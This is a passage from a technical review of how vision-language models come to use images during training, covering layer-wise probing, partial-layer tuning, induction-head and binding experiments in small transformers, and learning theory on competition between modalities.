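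Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is correlational. The checkpoints therefore show when the use of images increased, but not whether the direct pathway, the text-mediated pathway or both became stronger.

### Where in the model, and when

*Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (Long, Oh and colleagues, 2025) followed LLaVA-1.5 through instruction tuning with a measure that doesn't depend on the letters. The study ran each question with and without its image and measured the cosine distance $d$ between the two vectors at the last position, $z^{\ell}_{\text{vis}}$ and $z^{\ell}_{\text{blind}}$, at every layer $\ell$.

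They then separated the questions whose answer changed when the image was missing from those whose answer stayed the same. In the early layers, the distance was similar for both groups. From some layer $\ell^*$ onwards, it was clearly larger for the questions that needed the image. They call $\ell^*$ the visual integration point, and measure the total effect of the image as the average distance from there to the last layer $L$,

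$$\frac{1}{L - \ell^* + 1}\sum_{\ell=\ell^*}^{L} d\big(z^{\ell}_{\text{vis}},\, z^{\ell}_{\text{blind}}\big).$$

Across instruction-tuning checkpoints, the integration point stayed at around layer 12 while the total effect rose. Long and colleagues conclude that pretraining largely fixes where the model takes in visual information, and that tuning increases how much it takes in.

The location of the integration point is less certain than the rise. Long and colleagues picked the point by eye, and elsewhere in the paper they use layer 9 for the finished 7B model. They attribute its stability to both pretraining and the architecture, but the two explanations can't be separated using these checkpoints. The measure also uses only the last position, so it detects visual information there without showing whether it came directly from the image tokens or through the question.

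A smaller result suggests some changes happen early in instruction tuning. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) tracked "sink" tokens, image tokens that draw an unusual amount of attention in the vision encoder. The encoder stayed frozen, so any change had to come from the connector or the language model. During the connector stage, no single number in these tokens' vectors stood out. Early in instruction tuning, a few numbers became far larger than the rest, and mostly the same ones stayed large until the end. The language model evidently starts to treat these tokens specially soon after its weights begin to change, although this doesn't show what they contribute to an answer.

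### Comparing pictures with captions

Palacios and colleagues looked for the layers that instruction tuning changes most. They compared two prompts with the same question, one with a picture and the other with a caption in its place. If a model has learned to treat a picture like its description, the two prompts should produce similar internal vectors.

Their main measure, information imbalance, compares neighbourhoods. For each of $N$ picture prompts, they found the other picture prompt whose vector was closest. They then checked how close the same two examples were in caption form. Let $r_i$ be the rank of that neighbour among all the caption vectors, so that 1 means it is still the closest. The imbalance is

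$$\Delta_{\text{img}\to\text{text}} = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i.$$

With 1,000 prompts, an average rank of 10 gives an imbalance of 0.02. If pictures and captions were unrelated, the average rank would be about 500 and the imbalance about 1.

The imbalance depends on which set of vectors is the starting point. Suppose the picture vectors record only that there is a dog, while the caption vectors record a dog on a red sofa. Two prompts with similar caption vectors then also have similar picture vectors, but the reverse may not hold, since one dog may be on a sofa and the other on a beach. The imbalance is therefore lower from text to image than from image to text, which shows that the captions carry more information.

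At the last position, instruction tuning brought pictures and captions much closer together in the middle layers of every model compared. These were roughly layers 6 to 13 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 8 to 13 in InternVL2-8B and 16 to 22 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, captions remained more informative than pictures in the later layers. Some of the improvement could arise simply because a model that gives the same answer to both prompts tends to have similar vectors at the position where it answers.

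Their measurements on the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B avoid this problem, since the image tokens come before the question and can't contain its answer. The table compares the image tokens with the caption tokens in the middle layers, averaged over both directions of the imbalance. "Before" means after the connector stage, when the language model still had its text-only weights.

| Layers of the image tokens | Before instruction tuning | After |
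|---|---|---|
| Early (1–5) | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Middle (6–17) | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Late (18–32) | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Before tuning, image tokens in the late layers already matched the captions well, and tuning did not improve that match. Text-only weights were enough to turn the connector's output into something resembling a description, but only in the last part of the model. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' frozen model, in which image tokens came to resemble text late. Tuning improved the match in earlier layers. This may be why tuning helps, since an earlier match leaves more layers in which other tokens can take information from the image. The extra layers could matter most for the text-mediated pathway, though Palacios and colleagues did not test this.

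### Training only some of the layers

Comparing models before and after tuning shows which layers changed, but some of those changes may be unnecessary. Palacios and colleagues address this by training only certain layers. They keep the data and recipe the same as in the full run, so any difference in the outcome comes from which layers could learn. A knockout on the finished model can't show whether a layer needed to change during tuning, because a layer may be essential for answering even if it had already learned everything it needs during text pretraining.

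In LLaVA-1.5-7B, either layers 6 to 16 or all the other layers were trained. In OneVision-4B, it was either layers 8 to 25 or all the others. The connector was trained in every run, and the vision encoder was also trained in the OneVision runs. The table gives each score as a percentage of the fully tuned model's score.

| Tasks | LLaVA, layers 6–16 | LLaVA, other layers | OneVision, layers 8–25 | OneVision, other layers |
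|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on images | 98.2 | 92.5 | 101.2 | 98.5 |
| Open-ended questions on images | 100.2 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Matching images to precise captions | 101.1 | 95.1 | 100.3 | 100.5 |
| Writing captions | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| All image tasks | 98.9 | 93.7 | 100.4 | 98.0 |
| Text-only tasks | 99.4 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.1 |

Training only the middle layers was nearly as good as training all layers. The number of layers trained can't explain this, since the LLaVA run that trained 11 layers did better than the one that trained 21. Palacios and colleagues also trained blocks of eight neighbouring layers at different depths, and in both models the best blocks were in the early-to-middle layers. The advantage of the middle layers tended to be larger on benchmarks where removing the image lowers performance more, with a rank correlation of about 0.5.

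The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the LLaVA model with trained outer layers also became worse at tasks without images. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 41.9%, compared with 60.5% for the fully tuned model. Some of its shortfall on images may therefore come from damage to its general ability to answer such questions. OneVision had no such loss, and its gap on images was less than half as large.

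On the other hand, percentages of the full score make the gap look small. LLaVA-1.5-7B averages 57.6 across these benchmarks with the images and 27.4 without them, so a model that ignored every image would still keep almost half of the full score. If we count only the score above 27.4, training layers 6 to 16 keeps very roughly 98% of what the images contribute, and training the other layers keeps 88%. Still, 88% is high for a model whose middle layers were never trained on images. Those layers must either have been able to process images already or have been less necessary than the other results suggest.

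Palacios and colleagues don't report how well the model does with only the connector trained on the instruction data, so we don't know how much of either score required changing the language model.

OneVision's developers updated the whole model on 85 million image-text pairs before instruction tuning, so its language model had very likely adapted to images before these experiments began. Its runs show which layers benefit from further tuning. LLaVA is the better test of where a text-only model first has to change.

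### What happens to the pathways when layers are frozen

If a trained layer alters the vectors that reach a frozen attention head, that head may begin to attend to different tokens. The routes through layers 17 to 31 of LLaVA can therefore change even when those layers are frozen.

The experiment still narrows down the possible origins of the direct pathway. When Neo and colleagues blocked the final token of LLaVA-1.5 from reading an object's tokens, performance fell most when the block was around layers 15 to 24. The run that trained only layers 6 to 16 left most of those layers with Vicuna's text-only weights, but the model performed almost as well as the fully tuned one. This result has at least three possible explanations. The attention heads in the later layers may have inherited from Vicuna the ability to read objects from image tokens. The final token may have learned to read them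 earlier, within the trained layers. Or the model may have come to rely more on the question's words.

The same run could also help show whether part of the text-mediated pathway is inherited. In LLaVA, the question's tokens take in general image information in the first few layers and details of objects around layer 10. In this run, the first step falls in frozen layers and the second in trained ones. If the first step looked the same as in the fully tuned model, that would be good evidence that the attention weights behind it were inherited, since the connector would be the only part involved in that step that had adapted to images.

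We can't tell from benchmark scores which of these explanations is right. The runs do show that the language model needs to change mainly in its middle layers, and that changes to the late layers are mostly unnecessary for the tasks in the table.

### Reinforcement training

Reinforcement training seems to depend on different layers. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) repeated reinforcement training with a third of the layers frozen. Freezing the middle or last third removed most of the gains, while freezing the first third mattered much less. The late layers probably matter more here because the tasks involved long reasoning, such as mathematics problems with diagrams. When Li and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in the original model, most of the damage to text-only mathematics came from skipping late layers.

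Li and colleagues also compared three families of models before and after reinforcement training. In all three, the tokens the model generated while reasoning attended more to the image tokens in the middle and late layers after training, while the early layers hardly changed. But a separate measure of visual ability, the number of questions a model answers correctly only when given the image, did not rise consistently from one stage to the next. The models may have learned to use the image more while reasoning without getting better at perceiving it.

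The pattern in the early layers may depend on the training recipe. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) also reports more attention to the image in late layers, with a peak of 9.2% at layer 20. But it reports an even larger increase at layer 6 and a decrease in layers 8 to 13.

The most detailed series of checkpoints comes from *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to act in four simulated environments, including the grid puzzles FrozenLake and Sokoban, and examined the original model and ten later checkpoints. For each, they trained a small classifier to extract a fact about the picture, such as the number of boxes, from the model's internal vectors.

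In Sokoban, the classifier's accuracy on the vision encoder's output stayed between 21% and 24%. At layer 17 of the language model it rose from 48% to 64%, and at layer 35, the last, from 46% to 61%. Most of the improvement came within the first three checkpoints. The model also got better at answering direct questions about the pictures, by up to 11 percentage points, although it was rewarded only for how well it acted.

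Supervised training on expert demonstrations didn't improve those answers. This suggests that the kind of training affects how a model uses images, even in the same environments. However, the amount of training also differed. Going by the stated settings, reinforcement training used about 19,200 attempts per environment, while supervised training made four passes through 2,400 demonstrations.

Over the same checkpoints, the average attention to an image token, relative to all tokens, rose from 0.340 to 0.358. To test whether such a shift could cause the better answers, Zhang, Liao and colleagues added a constant $\lambda$ to every attention score for an image token in the second half of the original model. Accuracy on questions about the pictures rose by 5.0 points in FrozenLake, 2.9 in Sokoban and between 1 and 2 in the other two environments. Adding $\lambda$ to the scores for text tokens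 instead lowered accuracy in three environments and left it unchanged in the fourth.

The artificial shift was probably larger than the one that training produced. A constant of $\lambda$ multiplies an image token's weight by $e^{\lambda}$ before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The smallest positive constant tested was 0.25, which can raise attention to the image by up to 28%, whereas reinforcement training raised it by about 5% on average. The test shows that more attention to the image can help this model, but not that the small shift during training accounts for the gains.

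It also can't separate the two pathways. The constant applies to every position that reads from the image, so it strengthens both the final token's direct link to the image and the question's link to it.

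## What do small models trained from scratch show?

Nearly all the training runs in the previous section started from a large language model already trained on text, and most recipes were run only once. Researchers who train a small model from scratch can choose all of its training data and the order it sees them in, and they can repeat the run with different random seeds to see how much the result depends on chance. But the task has to be simple enough for a small model, so the results may not hold for large ones.

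### Matched models with and without images

An early comparison of this sort came out of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child encounters. In *Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Language Models Are Highly Modular*, Klerings, Bartelt and Mueller (2024) trained a small VLM called GIT with and without images, using three random seeds for each version. Half of the training data was plain text, much of it transcribed speech, and the other half was image captions. Both versions read the same text, but the text-only version did not get the images.

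Training on images did not make the models better at language. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, the version trained without images scored 72.0% and the version trained with them scored 70.0%. That difference is about as large as the variation between seeds.

Klerings and colleagues also estimated which 100 feed-forward neurons mattered most for each task in a GIT model trained with images. On two benchmarks, these neurons were almost entirely different when the model received the image than when it received only the text. In Flamingo, a VLM with a different architecture, the two sets overlapped considerably on one benchmark. Klerings and colleagues suggest this may be because Flamingo's text and image parts learn separately before training connects them, while GIT learns language and its link to images together. If so,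 the order of training affects which components a model uses, but the difference in architecture could also explain the greater overlap in Flamingo.

These models made little use of images, which limits what the comparison can show. On VQA, a set of questions about photographs, the analysed configuration averaged 52.6% with the image and 48.6% without it. Klerings and colleagues also left attention heads, which move information between tokens, to future work. Their learning curves suggest that grammar develops earlier than visual ability, since the model with images reached its best grammar scores early in training while its scores on image benchmarks kept rising.

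### How an induction head copies a label

Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, used a much more abstract task, which allowed them to follow attention heads as they formed. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of eight labelled examples and one unlabelled item,

$$x_1, \ell_1, x_2, \ell_2, \ldots, x_8, \ell_8, x_q,$$

and the model had to predict the label of $x_q$. Each item is a vector generated from one of $K$ classes,

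$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\,\eta}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of class $k$, $\eta$ is random noise, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much items of the same class differ. There are only 32 labels, so many classes share one.

A model can solve this task by memorising the label of every class, or by finding an example in the prompt from the same class as $x_q$ and copying that example's label. To measure copying, Huang and colleagues tested the models on classes absent from training, and on familiar classes whose labels they had shuffled. Memorised labels don't help in either test. More classes in the training data make memorising harder, so the model relies more on copying.

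Copying depends on induction heads, which attend to the label of a matching example and need an earlier head to prepare their input. Suppose the prompt contains a zebra labeled 3, a horse labeled 7, and then another zebra. In the first layer, a previous-token head passes information from each position to the next, so the position of the 3 also holds information about a zebra. In the second layer, the induction head at the final position matches the second zebra to that information, attends to the 3 and copies it to the output.

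Huang and colleagues tracked the strength of both steps during training. With $a^{(1)}$ and $a^{(2)}$ for the attention weights in the two layers, the measures are

$$\text{previous-token strength} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i} a^{(1)}_{i,\,i-1}, \qquad \text{induction strength} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} a^{(2)}_{q,\,j},$$

where $L$ is the length of the sequence, $q$ is the final position, and $M$ contains the positions of the labels that follow examples of the right class.

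### Adding a second modality

Once a model could do the task, Huang and colleagues introduced a second set of classes to stand in for images. A small connector mapped the new vectors into the space of the old ones, and each example became a triplet $x_i, x'_i, \ell_i$, with one vector from each modality and a shared label. They then trained the connector and the transformer together. In most of the experiments, both modalities were random clusters of vectors rather than real text or images.

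After pretraining on 8,192 classes in the first modality, the model needed only 256 classes in the second to reach about 97% accuracy. In this setting, the eight examples in a prompt came from two classes, so a model that copied a random label from the prompt would be right about half the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that the first stage builds the copying mechanism and the second only has to connect new vectors to it.

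To test this, they trained models on both modalities together from the start, keeping the same triplets. The roles of the two modalities now reversed. With 2,048 or 4,096 classes in the second modality, accuracy was 56 to 59% however many classes the first one had, which is little better than copying a label at random. With 8,192 classes in the second modality, accuracy rose to between 88 and 96%. (With 16,384 it was 87 to 89% in three of four settings but only 58% in the other, so the effect isn't entirely regular.)

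Huang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the layout of the sequence. Each label comes directly after the vector from the second modality, so a previous-token head most easily links the label to that vector. A model with no earlier training therefore builds its copying mechanism around the second modality. They don't report joint runs with the two vectors swapped, which would test this explanation directly.

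The model trained in two stages came to depend on both modalities. When Huang and colleagues replaced all the second-modality vectors with zeros, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 33.6%. Zeroing the first modality instead reduced accuracy to 6.3%, about chance level for 16 labels. These drops may exaggerate the dependence, because the model was never trained on vectors of zeros.

In an experiment that resembles the connector stage of a real VLM, Huang and colleagues froze the pretrained transformer and trained only a connector, using photographs from Mini-ImageNet as the second modality. With 16 classes of photographs, accuracy was about 58%, only slightly above the 50% expected from copying at random, since each prompt again contained two classes. They treat this result as evidence that few classes are enough. Accuracy did improve with more classes.

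### Which part of the circuit changes

During the second stage, previous-token strength stayed nearly constant while induction strength rose with accuracy. The same difference appears across runs with different training data. The table gives the correlation of each measure with accuracy across these runs, with five seeds each.

| Measure | One modality | Two modalities |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token strength, layer 1 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
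| Induction strength, layer 2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| How often the prediction is any label from the prompt | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The last correlation disappears because the models had already learned to copy from the prompt in the first stage and continued to do so in nearly every run. They still had to learn which label to copy. Using just the two head strengths, a statistical model could predict about 90% of the variation in accuracy between runs.

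A high correlation is expected, since a model that copies the right label will usually attend to it. Huang and colleagues therefore also disabled heads in the trained model, and accuracy fell from 97.0% to 19.9% without the previous-token head and to 6.2% without the induction head. The trained model needs both heads, but only an intervention during training, such as clamping the induction head's activations, could show that strengthening the induction head caused the improvement.

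### The same heads in Qwen2.5-VL

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and in Qwen2.5-3B, the text-only model it was built from. The task was to give a new image one of two labels, using labelled examples in the prompt. For the text-only model, they replaced the example images with written descriptions.

Seven of the VLM's ten strongest previous-token heads were among the parent's top 20, and Huang and colleagues report the same agreement for induction heads. Each model has 576 attention heads, so two random selections of these sizes would share less than one head on average.

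The result for induction heads is more informative than the one for previous-token heads. A previous-token head attends to the preceding position regardless of its contents, so it should score highly on any input, with or without images. An induction head has to match contents, so if the same induction heads match descriptions in the parent and pictures in the VLM, that is direct evidence of inheritance. This result differs from the small overlap that Nikankin and colleagues found between text and image circuits, but they compared effects on the answer, whereas Huang and colleagues compared attention patterns.

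The knockouts point the same way, although the test was small. The table shows accuracy on 50 questions.

| Heads disabled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| Top 5 previous-token heads | 0.65 |
| Top 5 induction heads | 0.58 |
| Both groups | 0.56 |
| Guessing | 0.50 |

Disabling the induction heads made the model answer eight fewer of the 50 questions correctly. Huang and colleagues do not report the effect of disabling five random heads, so some of that drop may be due to general damage to the model.

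Finally, they fine-tuned the VLM on 100 examples of this task for 500 steps and measured it every 25 steps. Previous-token strength stayed flat, induction strength rose with accuracy, and the model always predicted a label from the prompt. This matches the results from the small models and suggests that training refined the existing circuit.

However, the design of this experiment makes refinement the likely outcome. Huang and colleagues used LoRA, a method that restricts training to small, simple changes to the weights. They also tracked only the five heads of each type that were strongest at the start, so they would have missed any other heads that took over part of the work. The fine-tuning began with a finished VLM, so it doesn't show what happened when Qwen's developers first trained the language model on images. Huang and colleagues call the link to large models a "qualitative bridge".

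Size may also matter. In the first stage, larger versions of the small transformers memorised more and copied less when trained on the same data, but in the second stage, larger models needed fewer classes to copy well. As a check, Huang and colleagues compared real VLMs on six tasks that require learning from examples. Average accuracy was 30.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 32.9% for the 7B version. This is weak support, because larger models do better on most tasks.

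### From position to content

Training on images can also change how a model handles text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen models long lists of statements about what people like to eat and where they live, then asked where the person who likes a certain food lives. Surprisingly, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 63.5% on this text-only task, while the text-only Qwen3-8B averaged 48.2%. These models differ in much more than whether they were trained on images, so they then trained small models from scratch on a similar task.

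In the small version, the prompt has three parts. A description gives pairs such as "red circle, green triangle". A list then assigns an item to each shape, such as item A to the circle and item B to the triangle. The query is a colour. If it is "red", the right answer is item A. In the image version, pictures of the coloured shapes replace the description, while the list and the query remain text.

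To answer, the model has to connect the colour to the shape, which researchers call binding. There are two main ways to do it.

With *positional binding*, the query token "red" stores the position of the pair containing red, which is "first". Separately, the token "circle" in the list stores the position of the pair containing the circle, also "first". The final token then selects the item whose stored position matches. No single token combines colour and shape. This works well until a description has more pairs than those in training, because the model has not learned to use the extra positions.

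With *symbolic binding*, the token for "circle" in the description picks up "red" from the neighbouring token, and the model then matches colours or shapes directly. The number of pairs matters much less.

Buzeta and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on text descriptions of up to eight objects, then on images alone, and then on a mix of 20% images and 80% text. A final round of text-only training expanded the vocabulary to allow tests on longer descriptions. To see which kind of binding a model used, they patched internal vectors between pairs of prompts for which positional and symbolic binding would give different answers. The table gives accuracy on text descriptions with more than eight objects, with standard errors.

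| Training | Accuracy | Main type of binding |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% ± 4.0 | positional |
| Text, then text with noise tokens | 57.5% ± 6.8 | mostly positional |
| Text, images, then text again | 69.5% ± 3.3 | symbolic |
| The same, with noise tokens at the end | 83.6% ± 2.1 | symbolic |

The noise tokens are a control for sequence length. An image takes up many positions, 196 with some encoders, so training on images might help only because the model gets used to longer sequences. Buzeta and colleagues therefore inserted 100 meaningless tokens, which no other token could attend to, between the pairs of a text description. Training with these tokens helped, but less than training with images did.

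All four text-only models, each trained from a different seed, used positional binding. Buzeta and colleagues trained three more models from each of these, one per image encoder (ResNet-152, ViT and DINOv3). They excluded one of the 12 runs because it diverged, and the other 11 all developed symbolic binding.

Images probably account for only part of the rise from 37.2% to 69.5%, though. The image-trained models had already been trained with noise tokens, which by itself gave 57.5%. They had also practised an extra task, naming the shape that goes with a colour and the reverse, first in text and then with pictures. The text-only models did not practise this task, which may itself encourage a model to store colours and shapes together. A model given the extra task and the same amount of further training, all in text, would show how much the images added, but Buzeta and colleagues don't report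 one.

The paper's explanation for the change is that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position doesn't help predict the answer and positional binding stops working. The noise control does not test this very well. Putting exactly 100 noise tokens between consecutive pairs moves them further apart but keeps them evenly spaced, so a model can still use their positions. Noise of varying length would disrupt positional binding more.

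### Different routes after the same training

Buzeta and colleagues used attention knockout to trace the steps of each mechanism on text prompts. They found two versions of symbolic binding, one in which the model uses colour as the key that links the query to the right item, and another in which it uses shape. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy one run of each type lost when they blocked a link.

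| Blocked link | Text only, positional | Image-trained, colour as key | Image-trained, shape as key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape in the description reads its colour | 0 | 88 | 90 |
| Shape in the list reads the same shape in the description | 81 | 87 | 0 |
| Query reads the matching colour in the description | 84 | 12 | 0 |
| Query reads the shape in the description | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| Final token reads the query | 86 | 89 | 86 |
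| Final token reads the description | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The first row shows the main effect of training with images. The link between a shape and its colour, which played no role in the text-only model, became essential. Linear probes agree with this, as they recovered a shape's colour from its vector at most 4% of the time in the text-only run and at least 94% of the time from the second layer on in the run with colour as the key.

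The version that formed varied with the seed and the encoder, even though the task stayed the same. Something similar happened in the toy model, but seeing it in real transformers makes it more plausible that chance alone explains why LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL locate shapes by different routes.

In the Qwen models, the difference was one of degree. Buzeta and colleagues measured the ratio of symbolic to positional binding in three generations of these models, at the layer where patching had the most effect. The last two columns give average accuracy on the task about food and cities.

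| Generation | Ratio, text-only | Ratio, VLM | Accuracy, text-only | Accuracy, VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.38 | 1.50 | 30.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 34.5% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3 | 1.82 | 2.46 | 48.2% | 63.5% |

The ratio is higher in each VLM than in its text-only counterpart, which is consistent with the small-model results. But all three text-only models already relied more on symbolic than on positional binding, perhaps because ordinary text is too irregular for positions to be reliable. The size of the shift also doesn't closely match the gain in accuracy. Qwen2-VL's ratio rose more than Qwen2.5-VL's, yet its accuracy hardly changed. Something else in the VLMs' training, such as more training on long inputs, may account for part of the improvement in accuracy.

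### Refining a mechanism or replacing it

Huang and colleagues found that adding a modality refined an existing mechanism, while Buzeta and colleagues found that it led to one being replaced. The difference between their tasks may explain this. Copying the label of a matching example works equally well for both of Huang and colleagues' modalities, so a different method would have helped little. If Buzeta and colleagues are right, positional binding fails on images, so their model had to learn another method. It kept using that method for text, even after a final round of training without images.

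This fits the native VLMs that Serra and colleagues studied, which stopped using their route through the end-of-image marker only when fine-tuning blocked it. In adapted VLMs, image training may likewise change the text model's heads only where they don't already work on image tokens. Spatial relations would be a good place to look for such changes, because a sentence can state that the square is left of the circle, but in a picture the model has to infer this from the objects' positions.

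The small models also support the idea that native and adapted VLMs could form different pathways from similar data. Whether Huang and colleagues trained on one modality first or on both together determined which modality the copying mechanism depended on most. Prompt layout also mattered, as it does when a VLM's training examples place the question before the image.

None of these studies compared the direct and text-mediated pathways during training. Huang and colleagues' small models couldn't have shown the difference, since their prompts contain no question and the final token is itself a vector from the second modality. Buzeta and colleagues came closer. In all three circuits they traced, the final token took essentially nothing directly from the description and got the answer through the query and the list. They traced these circuits only on text prompts, but if the same were true when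 pictures replace the description, the model would be using a text-mediated pathway. Repeating the knockouts on image prompts at checkpoints from the image stage would show when that pathway formed.

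## What does learning theory predict when two routes can carry the same information?

Small transformers can end up with different routes after the same training, sometimes by chance. Learning theorists try to explain such outcomes using networks simple enough to describe with equations. None of the theories below is about VLMs, so their predictions for the direct and text-mediated pathways are by analogy.

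### Two paths to one target

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) analysed a network in which two separate paths, A and B, process the same input and add their outputs. The network is linear, meaning each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. The relationship between input and target then splits into independent features, and the network has to learn the strength $S$ of each one.

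Suppose each path has $D$ layers. Let $p_A$ be how strongly the last layer of path A carries a feature, and $q_A$ how strongly each earlier layer does. The path contributes $K_A = q_A^{D-1} p_A$ to the output, and training follows

$$\tau \frac{dq_A}{dt} = q_A^{D-2}\, p_A\,(S - K_A - K_B), \qquad \tau \frac{dp_A}{dt} = q_A^{D-1}\,(S - K_A - K_B),$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed. Path B follows the same equations with its own values. The bracket is the part of the feature that neither path has learned yet. Whatever A learns therefore leaves less for B, and both stop when nothing is missing. (The toy two-route model is the case of one path with one layer and another with two.)

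These equations make small early advantages grow in deep paths. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose $S = 1$ and every layer starts at 0.11 in path A and 0.10 in path B. Dividing one path's equation by the other's cancels the bracket and leaves a quantity that stays constant during training. For one-layer paths, this constant is the difference between the two layer strengths $a$ and $b$. For two-layer paths it is their ratio, and for three or more layers it is $1/b^{D-2} - 1/a^{D-2}$. The final shares follow from this constant.

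| Layers in each path | Final share of path A | Final share of path B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 54.8% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

Kleinman and colleagues created such an advantage by temporarily stopping path B from learning. They modelled this on Hubel and Wiesel's experiments, in which covering one eye of young kittens permanently damaged vision in that eye. Biologists call the window in which this can happen a critical learning period.

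In a network with four layers per path, blocking path B for the first 150 passes through the data left every feature in path A. A block of the same length starting at pass 400 affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and one starting at pass 750 made almost no difference. In solutions of the equations for depths from 2 to 13, the same early block had a larger effect in deeper paths. Networks with common nonlinear activation functions behaved similarly.

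In another run, Kleinman and colleagues blocked path B for the first 200 passes and also permanently removed one feature from path A. Once the block ended, path B learned only that feature, which suggests that a path that starts late learns only what the other path cannot carry.

Each attention step multiplies several learned matrices, so both visual pathways are deep in the sense of these equations. The text-mediated pathway is deeper because it takes two steps. If all their links started out equally weak, the direct pathway should come to handle any task that both can do, leaving the text-mediated pathway only the tasks that the direct one handles badly. This resembles Qwen3-VL, which names objects through the direct pathway and judges spatial relations through the question's words. But text pretraining has almost certainly made some links stronger than others, and the equations are very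 sensitive to the links' initial strengths.

### Competition near initialization

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved a related result for a network that receives two inputs, such as an image and a text. Each input $X^r$ has its own one-layer encoder, with a small group of neurons for each of $K$ classes. The network adds up their responses to get the score of class $j$,

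$$f_j = \sum_{l} \left[\sigma(w_{j,l,1} \cdot X^1) + \sigma(w_{j,l,2} \cdot X^2)\right].$$

The function $\sigma$ is zero for negative values, grows as $x^q$ with $q \ge 3$ for small positive ones, and is linear above a threshold. The theory assumes that each class has a characteristic feature in each input. With a small probability $\mu_r$, this feature is too faint in input $r$ to identify the class.

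Let $\Gamma_r$ measure how well the best neuron in encoder $r$ matches the feature of one particular class. Training then goes through two phases.

In the first phase, the weights are still close to their random starting values, so both matches are weak. Each training step changes them by roughly

$$\Gamma_r \leftarrow \Gamma_r + \eta A_r\, \Gamma_r^{\,q-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $A_r$ stays within a constant range. Because the exponent is at least 2, the better match grows disproportionately fast. (With $q = 3$, this is how a three-layer path grows in the previous example.) One encoder reaches the threshold while the other is still about where it started. The winner depends on the random starting weights and on how strong the feature is in the data. A stronger feature helps, but the weaker input always keeps some chance of winning.

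In the second phase, the winning neurons respond linearly and the training error drops quickly. The losing encoder stays near its starting level until training has almost converged, so the winning encoder stays ahead throughout.

The finished network gets every training example right, but it can do worse on new examples than a network trained on one input. Its test error is about $p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2$, where $p_r$ is the probability that input $r$ wins and $\mu_r$ is the fraction of cases in which input $r$ is insufficient. Suppose the first input is insufficient in 2% of cases and the second in 6%, and each wins half the time. The joint network then has an error of about 4%, compared with 2% for a network that uses only the first input.

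The theorem guarantees only that the losing encoder, used alone, gets at least a fraction $1/K$ of examples wrong. Huang, Lin and colleagues call this almost random guessing, which overstates the result, because guessing among $K$ classes is wrong $1 - 1/K$ of the time. If the classes are equally common, an encoder that fails completely on one class and is perfect on the rest has an error of $1/K$.

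Inputs compete separately for each class, so the same network can come to rely on different inputs for different classes. If visual pathways compete in this way, one model could use different pathways for different tasks, and repeated training runs could lead to different pathways for the same task. The choice would also come very early, before the training error has fallen much.

### Starting from trained parts

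The proof relies on random starting weights, which an adapted VLM doesn't have. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, extended the theory to encoders that train first separately and then together. Separate training can increase, preserve or reverse one input's advantage, or bring the two inputs close enough that the model keeps learning from both. They prove that the test error is at most of order $1/K^2$ when the inputs are balanced and at least of order $1/K$ when one dominates.

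Experiments on CREMA-D, a dataset of sound and video, illustrate the importance of the starting point. With separate audio training fixed at 5 passes, lengthening separate visual training from 1 pass to 100 raised the final accuracy from 60.1% to 81.3%. Some of that gain may simply come from the visual encoder's extra training.

Text-only pretraining is a very long first stage that trains only the language side. If the theory carries over, image training should first use whichever links pretraining left strongest. In a text-only model, the final token already attends to the question's words, which favours the second half of the text-mediated pathway, from those words to the final token. A longer connector stage, which improves only the image tokens, should favour whichever pathway the existing attention heads already support, even if benchmark scores hardly change.

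### Can later training undo an early preference?

*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022) begins with a linear network whose input sources share a hidden layer. Early in training, removing one source kept the network from learning to use another that was still useful. Without the hidden layer, the network learned to use each source independently of the others. The linear network with the hidden layer still reached the best solution later in training.

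This doesn't contradict the two-path network, which kept its early preference permanently because both ways of splitting the work produced exactly the same output, leaving no error to change the weights. In the network with a shared layer, the early arrangement was worse than the final one, and the remaining error pushed the weights away from it. By this logic, training would not replace an early pathway in a VLM if the alternative gave the same answers.

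Nonlinear networks also kept arrangements that did cost them accuracy. Kleinman and colleagues trained an image classifier with separate early layers for the left and right halves of each picture. They blurred the right half at the start of training, then continued for 180 passes with sharp images. For each unit near the output, they measured

$$RSV = \frac{V_{\text{left}} - V_{\text{right}}}{V_{\text{left}} + V_{\text{right}}},$$

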